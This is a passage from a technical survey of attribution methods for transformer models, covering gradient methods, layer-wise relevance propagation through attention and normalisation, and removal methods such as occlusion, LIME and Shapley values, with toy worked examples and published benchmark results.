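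Grad-CAM moves the calculation to a hidden layer. It was designed for convolutional networks, whose hidden layers consist of feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned feature appears at each location. In a vision transformer, the patch tokens take the place of the locations and the entries of their vectors take the place of the feature maps. If *h* is the vector of patch *p* at the chosen layer, the method first averages the gradient for entry *k* over all patches, then uses the averages as weights:

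*wₖ* = average over patches of ∂*y*/∂*hₚₖ*

score of patch *p* = max(0, Σ *wₖhₚₖ*)

If the classifier uses only the class token, the patch vectors leaving the last layer don't affect the logit and their gradients are all zero, so the vectors must come from before the last attention block. Averaging the gradients over patches loses information. Suppose one feature has a value of 3 in two patches, with a gradient of 1 in the first and −1 in the second. The average gradient is 0, so both patches score 0, although multiplying each value by its own gradient gives 3 and −3. A variant called HiResCAM keeps these separate products.

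### Four axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could settle which method is best. If deleting high-scoring pixels barely changes the output, the fault might lie with the method, the model or the unnatural image that deletion creates. They therefore proposed axioms, which are properties that any good attribution should have:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline.
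- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. A second part, also known as the dummy axiom, requires a score of 0 for any feature the function doesn't depend on.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however they compute it.

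The table shows which methods satisfy them, using the first part of sensitivity and signed gradients.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Linearity | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | no | no | yes | yes |
| Input × gradient | in special cases, such as linear models | no | yes | yes |
| SmoothGrad | no | no | yes | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes |
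| Grad-CAM | no | no | no | no |

The saturation example shows that the first three methods fail sensitivity. Grad-CAM fails implementation invariance because it depends on a hidden layer, and two networks can compute the same function with different hidden layers. It also fails linearity because it sets negative sums to zero, although Sarpong and Commey say it satisfies that property.

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness by the fundamental theorem of calculus, since the small changes in the output along the line from the baseline to the input add up to the total change. Sensitivity follows, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must account for the whole change. The method is implementation invariant because it depends only on the gradients of the function, and it is linear because differentiation and integration are both linear.

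The 2017 paper also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that satisfies these axioms and treats interchangeable features equally, but others later found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the argument by adding axioms, including one that forbids negative scores when no feature lowers the output on its way from the baseline to the input. They also point out that the method is sometimes undefined. For max(*x₁*, *x₂*) at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the two features are equal all along the line from baseline to input, where the function has no gradient.

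Methods that satisfy all four axioms can still disagree. For min(*x₁*, *x₂*) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to *x₁* because it is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input. Shapley values, which average over the orders in which features can switch from baseline to input, give each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring one answer over the other seems subjective. Sarpong and Commey also cite a result that no method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements.

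### What the baseline changes

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores only for a given baseline, and the baseline also affects how that sum is split between features. Sarpong and Commey use *x₁x₂* at (1, 1) as an example. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the baseline.

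For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline, which shows no objects and usually gets a near-zero score for any class. But the formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so a black pixel always scores 0. If a model recognises pandas by their black ears, the ears will be blank in the heatmap. A white baseline would hide white fur instead. Other options are to use the average training image, which is plain grey for the ImageNet photo collection, or to use many training images as baselines and average the scores.

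For text, they recommend an embedding of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so the embedding of a word with no importance would shrink to zero. Another choice is the mask token, which BERT saw during training in place of hidden words. Unlike the zero embedding, the mask token has a learned key and value, which affect the result. Suppose it has a score of 0 and a value of 1 in the toy head. Three mask tokens then produce an output of 1, which leaves only 0.5 to explain.

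| Word | Input × gradient | Integrated Gradients, zero embedding | Integrated Gradients, mask token |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 1 | 1.17 | 0.88 |
| acting | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| overall | 0 | 0 | −0.29 |
| Total | 1.33 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With the zero embedding, the weight of "superb" falls from 1/3 at the baseline to 1/4 at the input. Multiplying its average weight along the line, 0.29, by its value of 4 gives 1.17. With the mask token, "overall" counts against "positive" because its value of 0 is lower than the mask's value of 1. "Acting" has the same value as the mask, but it takes attention away from "superb", so its score is slightly negative. Both columns satisfy completeness, but they give "acting" different signs.

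Integrated Gradients takes nearly all its gradients at points between the baseline and the input, and for text these points don't correspond to real words, whichever baseline is used. Halfway from zero embeddings to the three-word review, the model receives three vectors of half the usual length, which match no word in the vocabulary. A vector halfway between the mask token and "superb" isn't a word's embedding either. The model learned only from embeddings of real tokens, so nothing in training determined how it behaves at these points. The problem is milder for images, because a photograph halfway to a black baseline is still a photograph, only darker.

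### Why transformer gradients are unreliable

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) traces much of the problem to multiplication and division. Older image networks consist mostly of steps that are linear around any given input. For such steps, the input × gradient scores add up to the output once one includes similar terms for the network's constants (its biases). With a product, the scores can add up to more than the output. For *x₁x₂* at (3, 2), the output is 6, but each input gets a score of 6, so the total is 12. Attention involves this kind of product because it multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input.

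Dividing by the standard deviation during normalisation removes a vector's scale. For example, (3, 1), which has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, becomes (1, −1), and so does (6, 2). Since scaling the vector doesn't change the output, its input × gradient scores must add up to zero. ViT normalises the class token's vector just before the final layer, so the scores for the vector before normalisation add up to zero whatever the logit is.

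Normalisation can also make Integrated Gradients inaccurate. Shrinking a vector towards zero hardly changes its normalised form until something else, such as position information, outweighs it. Much of the change in output may then occur in a short stretch of the line from baseline to input that evenly spaced points miss. Mehri and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients with 50 points for 100 images on seven vision transformers, and the sum of the scores differed from the correct value by 6.2 on average. They also prove that no fixed number of points can rule out such errors.

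The softmax is a source of noise in the gradient. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) writes each layer as an input-dependent matrix *L*(*X*) applied to the input *X*, plus a constant. In attention, this matrix contains the attention weights, which the softmax produces. The gradient is then the matrix itself plus a term for how the matrix would change if the input did. This term can be large even when the matrix is almost constant. For instance, 1 + 0.01 sin(1000*x*) stays within 1% of 1, but its slope swings between −10 and 10.

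Another problem is that pixel heatmaps for vision transformers can show a grid. The same learned matrix converts every patch into an embedding, so the backward pass sends every patch's gradient through that matrix. This can imprint a similar pattern on each patch.

### Correcting the gradient

LibraGrad changes the backward pass without changing the model's predictions. It treats the attention weights and the divisor in normalisation as constants, so gradients flow only through the values and the numerator. Where two branches of a feed-forward block multiply each other, it halves the gradient of each. In the toy head, corrected input × gradient gives 1, 0.5 and 0, again the products of weight and value. These scores add up to 1.5, but they leave out the effect of "acting" on the attention weights.

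Mehri and colleagues tested the correction on seven vision transformers, six of them large, using 1,000 ImageNet images. They covered the highest-scoring parts of each image first and measured how much the model's predictions changed from its original ones. Higher numbers in the table mean that covering these parts changed the predictions more. FullGrad+ adds up input × gradient scores from every layer, including terms for the biases.

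| Method | Ordinary gradient | Corrected gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 30.7 | 45.1 |
| Grad-CAM+ (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 39.8 | 46.7 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 |

Integrated Gradients reached only 32.1, compared with 25.4 for random scores, so satisfying all four axioms in theory gave it little advantage here. The figures for gradient-weighted attention cover only six models, because the seventh has no class token. Normalisation was a bigger problem than attention in a separate test on one model, where FullGrad+ fell from 71.7 to 49.9 without the correction for normalisation and to 65.2 without the one for attention.

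The correction does not always help, although Mehri and colleagues describe the improvement as universal. In their own tests on medical X-rays, it lowered the result for input × gradient from 25.5 to 21.6. On the DeiT3-H model, it reduced the match between Grad-CAM+ heatmaps and object outlines from 60.3 to 46.7. The corrected scores also lack implementation invariance, because they depend on which factors one holds constant. For *x₁x₂* at (3, 2), holding *x₁* constant gives all 6 points to *x₂*, holding *x₂* constant gives them all to *x₁*, and halving both gradients gives each input 3.

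DAVE makes a similar correction by discarding the second part of the gradient. To remove the grid, it also rotates the image by up to 20 degrees in either direction, adds a little noise, computes the corrected gradient and rotates the result back. It averages 50 such samples, which blurs the grid because rotating back realigns the object's features but not the patch grid. It then multiplies the average by the input.

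Wróbel and colleagues tested DAVE on 500 grids, each made of four ImageNet photographs of different classes. They measured what share of the positive attribution for a class fell on the photograph of that class. An even spread across the grid would give 25%.

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 32.7% | 30.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3% | 30.2% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
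| Integrated Gradients | 39.9% | 36.1% | 31.7% | 37.0% |
| AttnLRP | 58.4% | 54.6% | 53.8% | 37.5% |
| DAVE | 60.2% | 63.5% | 65.8% | 51.3% |

AttnLRP is a relevance propagation method that also amounts to a modified gradient. In a second test, DAVE placed 78.6% of its positive attribution inside the object's bounding box on ViT-B, behind the 80.8% of Chefer and colleagues' first method, but it led on the other three models. Bounding boxes, like the object outlines used to test DETR, measure plausibility more than faithfulness. Wróbel and colleagues also deleted pixels from the lowest score upwards, and the class probability stayed highest with DAVE. This supports DAVE's low scores but doesn't show that it ranks the most important pixels correctly. Because DAVE averages over slightly rotated versions of the image, its heatmap describes the model's behaviour across all of them and could blur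 evidence that depends on the exact angle.

Other methods apply Integrated Gradients inside the network. Barkan and colleagues vary the image and the last layer's attention matrices together, with ten steps for each, so one heatmap takes 100 combinations. Mersha and Kalita's context-aware layer-wise Integrated Gradients computes word scores at every layer, starting from a baseline for that layer's hidden vectors. It then rescales the scores, multiplies them by the gradients of the attention weights, and combines the layers by matrix multiplication, as in rollout. Mersha and Kalita describe the final scores as conserving relevance, but after the rescaling and multiplication by gradients, they need not add up to the change in the logit.

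Mersha and Kalita tested the method on sentiment, news-topic and Amharic hate-speech classifiers and on an image model, repeating each experiment ten times. On film reviews in which people had marked the reasons, it agreed with the markings better than the baseline methods. In one positive review, ordinary Integrated Gradients gave a large score to the class token and negative scores to "this" and "movie", while the new method concentrated on "absolutely" and "amazing". They consider this an improvement because it fits human intuition. But the class token is part of the input, and BERT may actually depend on it.

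## How does relevance propagation pass through attention?

Like LibraGrad, an older family of methods called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats parts of the model as constants. Researchers introduced LRP in 2015 to explain image classifiers pixel by pixel. It treats the logit of one class as relevance and passes it back through the model layer by layer. Under a rule called conservation, the total relevance must stay the same at every layer. If this rule holds down to the input, the input scores add up to the logit.

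### Dividing relevance in a linear layer

The output of a neuron in a linear layer is a sum, *z* = Σ *xᵢwᵢ* + *b*, with inputs *xᵢ*, learned weights *wᵢ* and a constant *b*, the bias. The *ε*-rule divides the neuron's relevance *R* in proportion to the terms of the sum:

*Rᵢ* = *xᵢwᵢ* / (*z* + *ε*) × *R*

Suppose the terms are 6 and −2, so *z* is 4, and the neuron receives a relevance of 2 from the layer above. Ignoring *ε*, the inputs get 6/4 × 2 = 3 and −2/4 × 2 = −1, which add up to 2. With a bias of 4, *z* would be 8 and the inputs would get 1.5 and −0.5. The remaining 1 is assigned to the bias and isn't passed to the layer below, so in a network with biases the input scores don't quite add up to the logit.

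The small number *ε* has the same sign as *z* and prevents division by almost zero. If the terms were 6 and −5.99, a relevance of 1 would become 600 and −599. An *ε* of 0.09 shrinks these scores to 60 and −59.9, but they add up to only 0.1 instead of 1. Programs normally use a far smaller *ε*, such as one millionth, which loses almost no relevance.

An activation function has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged.

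### Where attention breaks the rule

In an attention head, the weights and the values both depend on the input, so either could receive relevance. If we treat the attention weights as the fixed weights of a linear layer, the *ε*-rule divides the toy head's output of 1.5 among the values as 1, 0.5 and 0. If we treat the values as fixed instead, the attention weights receive the same three amounts. Applying the rule both ways assigns a total of 3, twice the available relevance.

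An early adaptation, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), used relevance to score whole heads and did not propagate it to the input. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) examined the full path and identified which layers break conservation. For a linear layer, the *ε*-rule with *ε* = 0 gives the same result as input × gradient, so they could check layer by layer whether input × gradient keeps total relevance constant.

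In an attention head, the total relevance changes by an amount that depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the value vectors being averaged. In the toy head, the input × gradient scores added up to 1.33 instead of 1.5. The difference of −0.17 equals the attention-weighted covariance between the scores (0, 0.69, 0) and the values (4, 1, 0). Scores and values are likely to covary in practice because the model computes both from the same token vectors.

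Normalisation is worse, because the relevance scores for its input vector add up to almost zero. By Ali and colleagues' formula, only about a millionth of the relevance passes through when the variance is 1 and the small constant that prevents division by zero is one millionth.

### Holding the attention weights fixed

Ali and colleagues' solution, conservative propagation, treats the attention weights and the divisor in normalisation as constants, as LibraGrad later did. Both steps are then linear, so the *ε*-rule applies, and the words in the toy head get 1, 0.5 and 0. Programmers can implement this without writing new propagation rules, by marking the two quantities as constants in the model's code and computing input × gradient as usual.

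To test the method, Ali and colleagues started from a text of blank tokens and restored the real ones in order of relevance score, highest first. They measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better.

| Method | IMDb reviews | Film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.673 | 0.664 |
| Attention rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.872 | 0.821 |
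| Input × gradient | 0.920 | 0.847 |
| With constant attention weights | 0.911 | 0.855 |
| With constant divisor | 0.935 | 0.907 |
| With both | 0.939 | 0.908 |

Nearly all the improvement over input × gradient came from the normalisation rule, and the attention rule alone made the result on IMDb slightly worse. LibraGrad later reported a similar pattern in a test on one vision transformer.

Ali and colleagues also used the method to look for bias in a DistilBERT sentiment classifier by comparing the relevance of people's names in film reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. But "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed predictions most strongly towards positive, while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" were among the names that pushed them most strongly towards negative.

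When attention weights are treated as constants, queries and keys get no relevance, so the scores show what each word contributed to the head's output but not why the head attended to that word.

### Splitting relevance between weights and values

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) propagates relevance through the attention weights as well. When two numbers are multiplied, it gives each half of the product's relevance. This split matches the Shapley value with a baseline of zero, because the product is zero unless both factors are present, so they contribute equally.

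In the toy head, the values get 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the attention weights get the same. The relevance of the weights must then pass back through the softmax to the attention scores *sᵢ*. For this step, Achtibat and colleagues approximate the softmax by a straight line at the current input, which leads to the rule

*R*(*sᵢ*) = *sᵢ* × (*R*(*aᵢ*) − *aᵢ* × Σ *R*(*aⱼ*))

The relevance of the attention weights adds up to 0.75. For "acting", the rule gives 0.69 × (0.25 − 0.5 × 0.75) = −0.087. The other two words get 0 because their attention scores are 0. Each attention score is a product of a query and a key, so the −0.087 is split equally between the class token's query and the key of "acting".

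| Part of the input | Conservative propagation | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 1 | 0.5 |
| acting | 0.5 | 0.25 − 0.043 = 0.21 |
| overall | 0 | 0 |
| class token | 0 | −0.043 |
| Total | 1.5 | 0.66 |

The negative term reflects the attention that "acting" takes away from "superb", an effect that conservative propagation can't show.

### Does the softmax step conserve relevance?

Relevance propagation does not pass through attention in the ordinary sense. A relevance of 0.75 enters the softmax step and −0.087 comes out, so 0.84 of the original 1.5 never reaches the input. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this technically violates conservation, but they assign the missing part to a hidden bias term and regard it as "preserved, rather than lost". They argue that the softmax contains something like a bias because it outputs equal weights even when every attention score is zero.

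The toy head supports this argument. With all three scores at zero, each word would have a weight of 1/3 and the output would be 1.67. The actual attention scores change this by only −0.17, so it makes sense for them to receive little relevance. Achtibat and colleagues value conservation because it relates the size of each score to the output. But a heatmap doesn't show the bias, so a reader can't recover the output of 1.5 from scores that add up to 0.66. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the AttnLRP paper, states explicitly that the softmax rule does not conserve relevance.

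Forcing conservation is worse because relevance scores can become extremely large. Earlier methods either passed relevance through the softmax unchanged or divided the bias's share equally among the inputs. In the toy head, passing it unchanged would give the attention score of "superb" a relevance of 0.5, although the score is 0. Suppose that score is the sum of two query-key products, 1 and −1. Dividing the relevance in proportion to these products means dividing by their sum, which is zero. With an *ε* of one millionth added to the denominator, the products would get relevances of about 500,000 and −500,000. Achtibat and colleagues saw this in LLaMA 2-7B, where both approaches produced scores of around 10¹⁵ and heatmaps that looked like random noise.

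### How much the extra rules help

Achtibat and colleagues tested their method by replacing tokens with zeros, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order. They then measured the area between the two output curves, where a larger area is better.

| Method | ViT-B, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7B, next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
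| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Conservative propagation | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP's large advantage on images comes mostly from its rule for linear layers rather than its treatment of attention. For vision transformers, it replaces the *ε*-rule in these layers with the *γ*-rule, which reduces noise by giving extra weight to terms with the same sign as the neuron's output. With *γ* = 1, the terms 6 and −2 count as 12 and −2, so a relevance of 2 divides into 2.4 and −0.4 instead of 3 and −1. Conservative propagation with the *γ*-rule scored 6.06, almost the same as AttnLRP. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in vision transformers when efficiency matters, and say that *γ* needs tuning for each model and dataset.

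On text, both methods used the *ε*-rule, so the difference comes from how they treat products and the softmax. The difference was largest for Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that uses a softmax to choose which feed-forward blocks process each token. For questions that Mixtral answered correctly, AttnLRP's top-scoring token was in the marked answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for conservative propagation. This result measures plausibility, since the model may also have needed words outside the marked answer.

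AttnLRP also scores every neuron as it propagates relevance back to the input. The language model Phi-1.5 completed the prompt "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and Achtibat and colleagues found that a neuron with high relevance for this prediction responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This shows that the neurons affect the output, but not how much "Arctic" depended on the first neuron, because the researchers made both changes at once.

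### AttnLRP as a modified gradient

Arras and colleagues proved that AttnLRP is input × gradient with a few changes to the backward pass. The softmax rule is simply the ordinary input × gradient for that step. For a product *xy*, the program computes

½*xy* + constant copy of ½*xy*

The product still equals *xy*, but its gradient is halved, so each factor receives half the relevance. An activation function *g*(*x*) becomes *x* times *g*(*x*)/*x*, with the ratio treated as a constant. The divisor in normalisation is also treated as a constant, as in conservative propagation.

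This version needs no *ε* and takes one backward pass. It ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as LXT, the original AttnLRP software, on BERT-base and about 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B. Other papers have adopted the idea, including *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which uses it to measure how much a forecasting model relies on each input. The equivalence also means that AttnLRP keeps the softmax gradient, which DAVE discards as a source of noise.

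Relevance propagation needs a suitable rule for every kind of operation in a model, so a new architecture may require new rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid this by attaching rules to the basic operations that the software records as the model runs, instead of to whole layers.

### Relevance for positions

A token's position is also part of the input. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier rules gave position no relevance of its own. In models such as BERT and ViT, the first layer receives the sum of a token's embedding and a position vector, so the *ε*-rule can divide relevance between the two. If one entry of the sum is 4, with 3 from the embedding and 1 from the position vector, a relevance of 2 splits into 1.5 and 0.5. In three sizes of the vision transformer DeiT, positions accounted for between 9% and 22% of the total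 relevance.

Many language models instead use rotary positions, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as another factor in a product, so the rotation gets half the relevance of each query and key in every layer. To get one score per token, they add up the positive relevance of the word and its positions over all layers, so the final scores omit negative evidence and don't conserve relevance. Their proof of conservation for rotary models also assumes that the underlying method conserves relevance, but AttnLRP doesn't do so at the softmax.

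Including positions usually improved the results slightly. On IMDb reviews with LLaMA 2-7B, restoring tokens in order of their scores gave an area of 0.796, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP alone. On DeiT, the scores identified unimportant patches more accurately for all three model sizes, but identified the most important patches less accurately in half of the comparisons.

Scores from positions alone did nearly as well as AttnLRP (0.771 on the IMDb test). Bakish and colleagues conclude that positions carry a significant part of the signal. But under their rule for position vectors, a position's relevance is a share of the relevance that reached that token, so it will tend to be high wherever AttnLRP's score is high. Moving tokens around would test more directly how much the model depends on position.

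Bakish and colleagues also describe a small model whose output depends only on positions, and they call earlier rules unfaithful for giving both of its tokens a score of 0. That score is correct for the words themselves, because swapping either token for a different one would leave the output unchanged, but the explanation lacks a separate score for position.

### Brackets and leave-one-out scores

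You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, raised two objections to AttnLRP. The first is that its rule for products violates implementation invariance. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the scores depend on which multiplication the program does first:

- **(2 × 3) × 4:** the 4 gets half of 24, which is 12, and the 2 and the 3 share the other half, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12.
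- **2 × (3 × 4):** the 2 gets 12, and the scores are 12, 6 and 6.

Multiplying all three numbers in one step would give each a relevance of 8, since AttnLRP's general rule divides relevance equally among all the factors. Leave-one-out scores don't depend on the order of multiplication, because setting any of the numbers to zero removes the whole 24.

To see whether this matters in a trained network, You et al. built a small classifier of handwritten digits with linear attention, which has no softmax. Without a softmax, a program can multiply queries by keys first or keys by values first and get the same output. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, and neither version's scores correlated with leave-one-out scores (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but their correlation with leave-one-out scores was −0.37, so implementation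 invariance didn't ensure agreement with leave-one-out. In standard attention, the softmax between the two multiplications prevents this reordering. You et al. suggest that a similar problem may exist there but don't demonstrate it.

Their second objection is to the softmax rule, whose straight-line approximation can be wrong for a change as large as removing a word. They tested this on two existing BERT classifiers, masking one token at a time to obtain leave-one-out scores. They also deleted tokens cumulatively. The deletion gap in the table is how much higher the output stayed when the least relevant tokens were deleted first than when the most relevant were deleted first.

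| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, sentences | Deletion gap, sentences | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDb | Deletion gap, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Conservative propagation | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

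On single sentences, conservative propagation agreed with leave-one-out scores far better than AttnLRP did, but the two were almost equal on the longer IMDb reviews. You et al. write that AttnLRP does better on insertion and deletion tests, but their results show only a small advantage, and only for sentences. On IMDb, conservative propagation had the larger deletion gap.

Leave-one-out scores themselves had smaller deletion gaps than either method. Removing one word from an intact review is a different test from removing many one after another, so a method can do well on one and poorly on the other. The masked inputs may also be unlike anything BERT saw in training, as You and colleagues acknowledge.

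A mixture of the two rules sometimes worked better than either alone. On sentences, holding the attention weights constant only in layers 3 to 12 raised the deletion gap to 0.95, with a correlation of 0.53. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The IMDb results fit this conclusion less well, because holding the weights constant in only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

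The softmax rule can help. In the toy head, AttnLRP's word scores correlate slightly better with the leave-one-out scores than conservative propagation's do (0.91 versus 0.87), because the softmax step lowers the score of "acting". The problem in BERT may come from errors that build up over many layers.

Conservative propagation is therefore better for approximating the effect of removing single words from short texts, at least in BERT. It also keeps the total relevance closer to the logit. AttnLRP has stronger deletion results on LLaMA 2, and only AttnLRP can attribute a prediction to queries and keys. Neither method is better on every model. Arras and colleagues compared the two methods on more than 28,000 Wikipedia sentences in which the model had to choose a singular or plural verb. They checked how often the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

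| Model | Conservative propagation | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| BERT-large | 56.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-2 small | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69.0% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 88.5% |

AttnLRP did better on BERT and Llama, while conservative propagation did better on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the three model families have similar components.

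## What can be learned by removing parts of the input?

Unlike gradients and relevance propagation, most removal methods need only the model's outputs, so they work with any model that returns a score, even one available only through a web interface. However, they require running the model many times, and the user has to decide which combinations of parts to remove and what to replace them with.

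### Covering one part at a time

Occlusion extends the leave-one-out score from tokens to parts of any kind, such as a covered square of an image:

occlusion score of part *i* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i*)

An input with *n* parts takes *n* + 1 runs.

Occlusion can mislead when parts of the input depend on each other. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "excellent", and either word alone gives an output of 1. Removing one of them changes nothing, so both score 0. If the model instead needs both words to output 1, removing either one lowers the output to 0, so each scores 1 and the total is 2. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses the second case to prove that leave-one-out scores need not add up to the output. The first case is common in images, where an object usually covers many patches and the model can recognise it without any one of them.

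### Removing random combinations

One remedy is to remove many parts at once, in different combinations. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply an image by *N* random masks, run the model on each masked image and average the masks, weighted by the model's outputs:

score of a pixel = Σ *f*(image × *Mₖ*) × *Mₖ*(pixel) / (*N* × average mask value)

*Mₖ*(pixel) is 1 if mask *k* keeps the pixel and 0 if it hides it. Masking each pixel independently would require a huge number of samples and produce speckled images, which can make a model's outputs erratic. RISE therefore draws a coarse grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it with smooth edges and shifts it by a random distance. In a photograph of sheep that a model had also labelled "cow", the heatmap for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

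*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the smooth edges, the RISE score is the average output when the pixel is visible. We can calculate this for the toy review from the outputs for all eight combinations of words:

| Words kept | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| superb | 4 |
| acting | 1 |
| overall | 0 |
| superb, acting | 2 |
| superb, overall | 2 |
| acting, overall | 0.67 |
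| all three | 1.5 |

The 0 in the first row is a convention, because an attention head with no words has nothing to average. If every combination is equally likely, "superb" scores (4 + 2 + 2 + 1.5)/4 = 2.38, "acting" scores 1.29 and "overall" scores 1.04. The score for "overall" is positive even though the average output is higher without the word (1.75). RISE doesn't subtract the average output when a part is hidden, so its scores can rank the parts, but the sign of a score doesn't show whether the part raises or lowers the output.

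LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also starts from random combinations. It fits a linear model to the outputs:

*f*(combination) ≈ *w*₀ + Σ *wᵢzᵢ*

where *zᵢ* is 1 if part *i* is present and 0 if not. The coefficients *wᵢ* are the scores. The fit gives more weight to combinations close to the original input and sets most coefficients to zero to keep the explanation short. For images, the parts are superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. LIME needs one run per sampled combination, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that its scores are uncertain, partly because of the sampling.

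LIME's scores for the toy review are 1.96, −0.21 and −0.71 when all eight combinations are weighted equally and no coefficients are forced to zero. The fitted model predicts 1.92 for the full review instead of 1.5, because a linear formula can't reproduce how the attention each word gets depends on the other words present.

### Shapley values

Shapley values remove this discrepancy. If words are added to an empty review one at a time, each word changes the output by an amount that depends on which words are already there. A word's Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order.

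| Order of adding | superb | acting | overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb, acting, overall | 4 | −2 | −0.5 |
| superb, overall, acting | 4 | −0.5 | −2 |
| acting, superb, overall | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| acting, overall, superb | 0.83 | 1 | −0.33 |
| overall, superb, acting | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| overall, acting, superb | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2.11** | **−0.06** | **−0.56** |

Each row adds up to 1.5, so the averages do too. With *v*(*S*) for the output when only the parts in *S* are present, the general formula is

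*φᵢ* = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come before *i*. Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom while treating interchangeable parts equally.

The leave-one-out score is the change a word makes when it is added last. For "superb" this is 0.83, because the other two words already take up attention. When "superb" is added first, it raises the output by 4, which is the main reason its Shapley value is so much higher. "Acting" has a leave-one-out score of −0.5 but a Shapley value close to zero, which averages changes ranging from −2, when the word is added to "superb", to +1, when it is added first. A word with a Shapley value close to zero can therefore still affect the output.

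The leave-one-out score is the right one for finding out what would happen if a word were deleted from this review. Shapley values divide credit among the words, and they depend partly on the model's outputs for reviews that nobody wrote, including the empty one. Setting the empty review's output to 1 instead of 0 leaves the leave-one-out scores the same, but it lowers the change from adding the first word by 1 in every order. Each word comes first in a third of the orders, so each Shapley value falls by 1/3, giving 1.78, −0.39 and −0.89.

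### How many runs Shapley values need

Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on all 2ⁿ combinations of the input's *n* parts. That is 8 runs for three words, about a million for 20 words and about 10⁵⁹ for an image split into 196 patches. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes the usual shortcut of averaging over a random sample of the orders in which parts can be added, but each order takes about *n* runs.

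KernelSHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), usually needs fewer runs for the same accuracy because it estimates all the scores together. Like LIME, it fits a linear model to the outputs for different combinations. The difference is in the weights, which *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) gives for a combination that keeps *k* of *n* parts as proportional to

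(*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*)]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of combinations of that size. With ten parts, a combination that keeps one part counts 70 times as much as one that keeps five. The fit must also match the outputs for the empty and the full input exactly. With these weights and every combination included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

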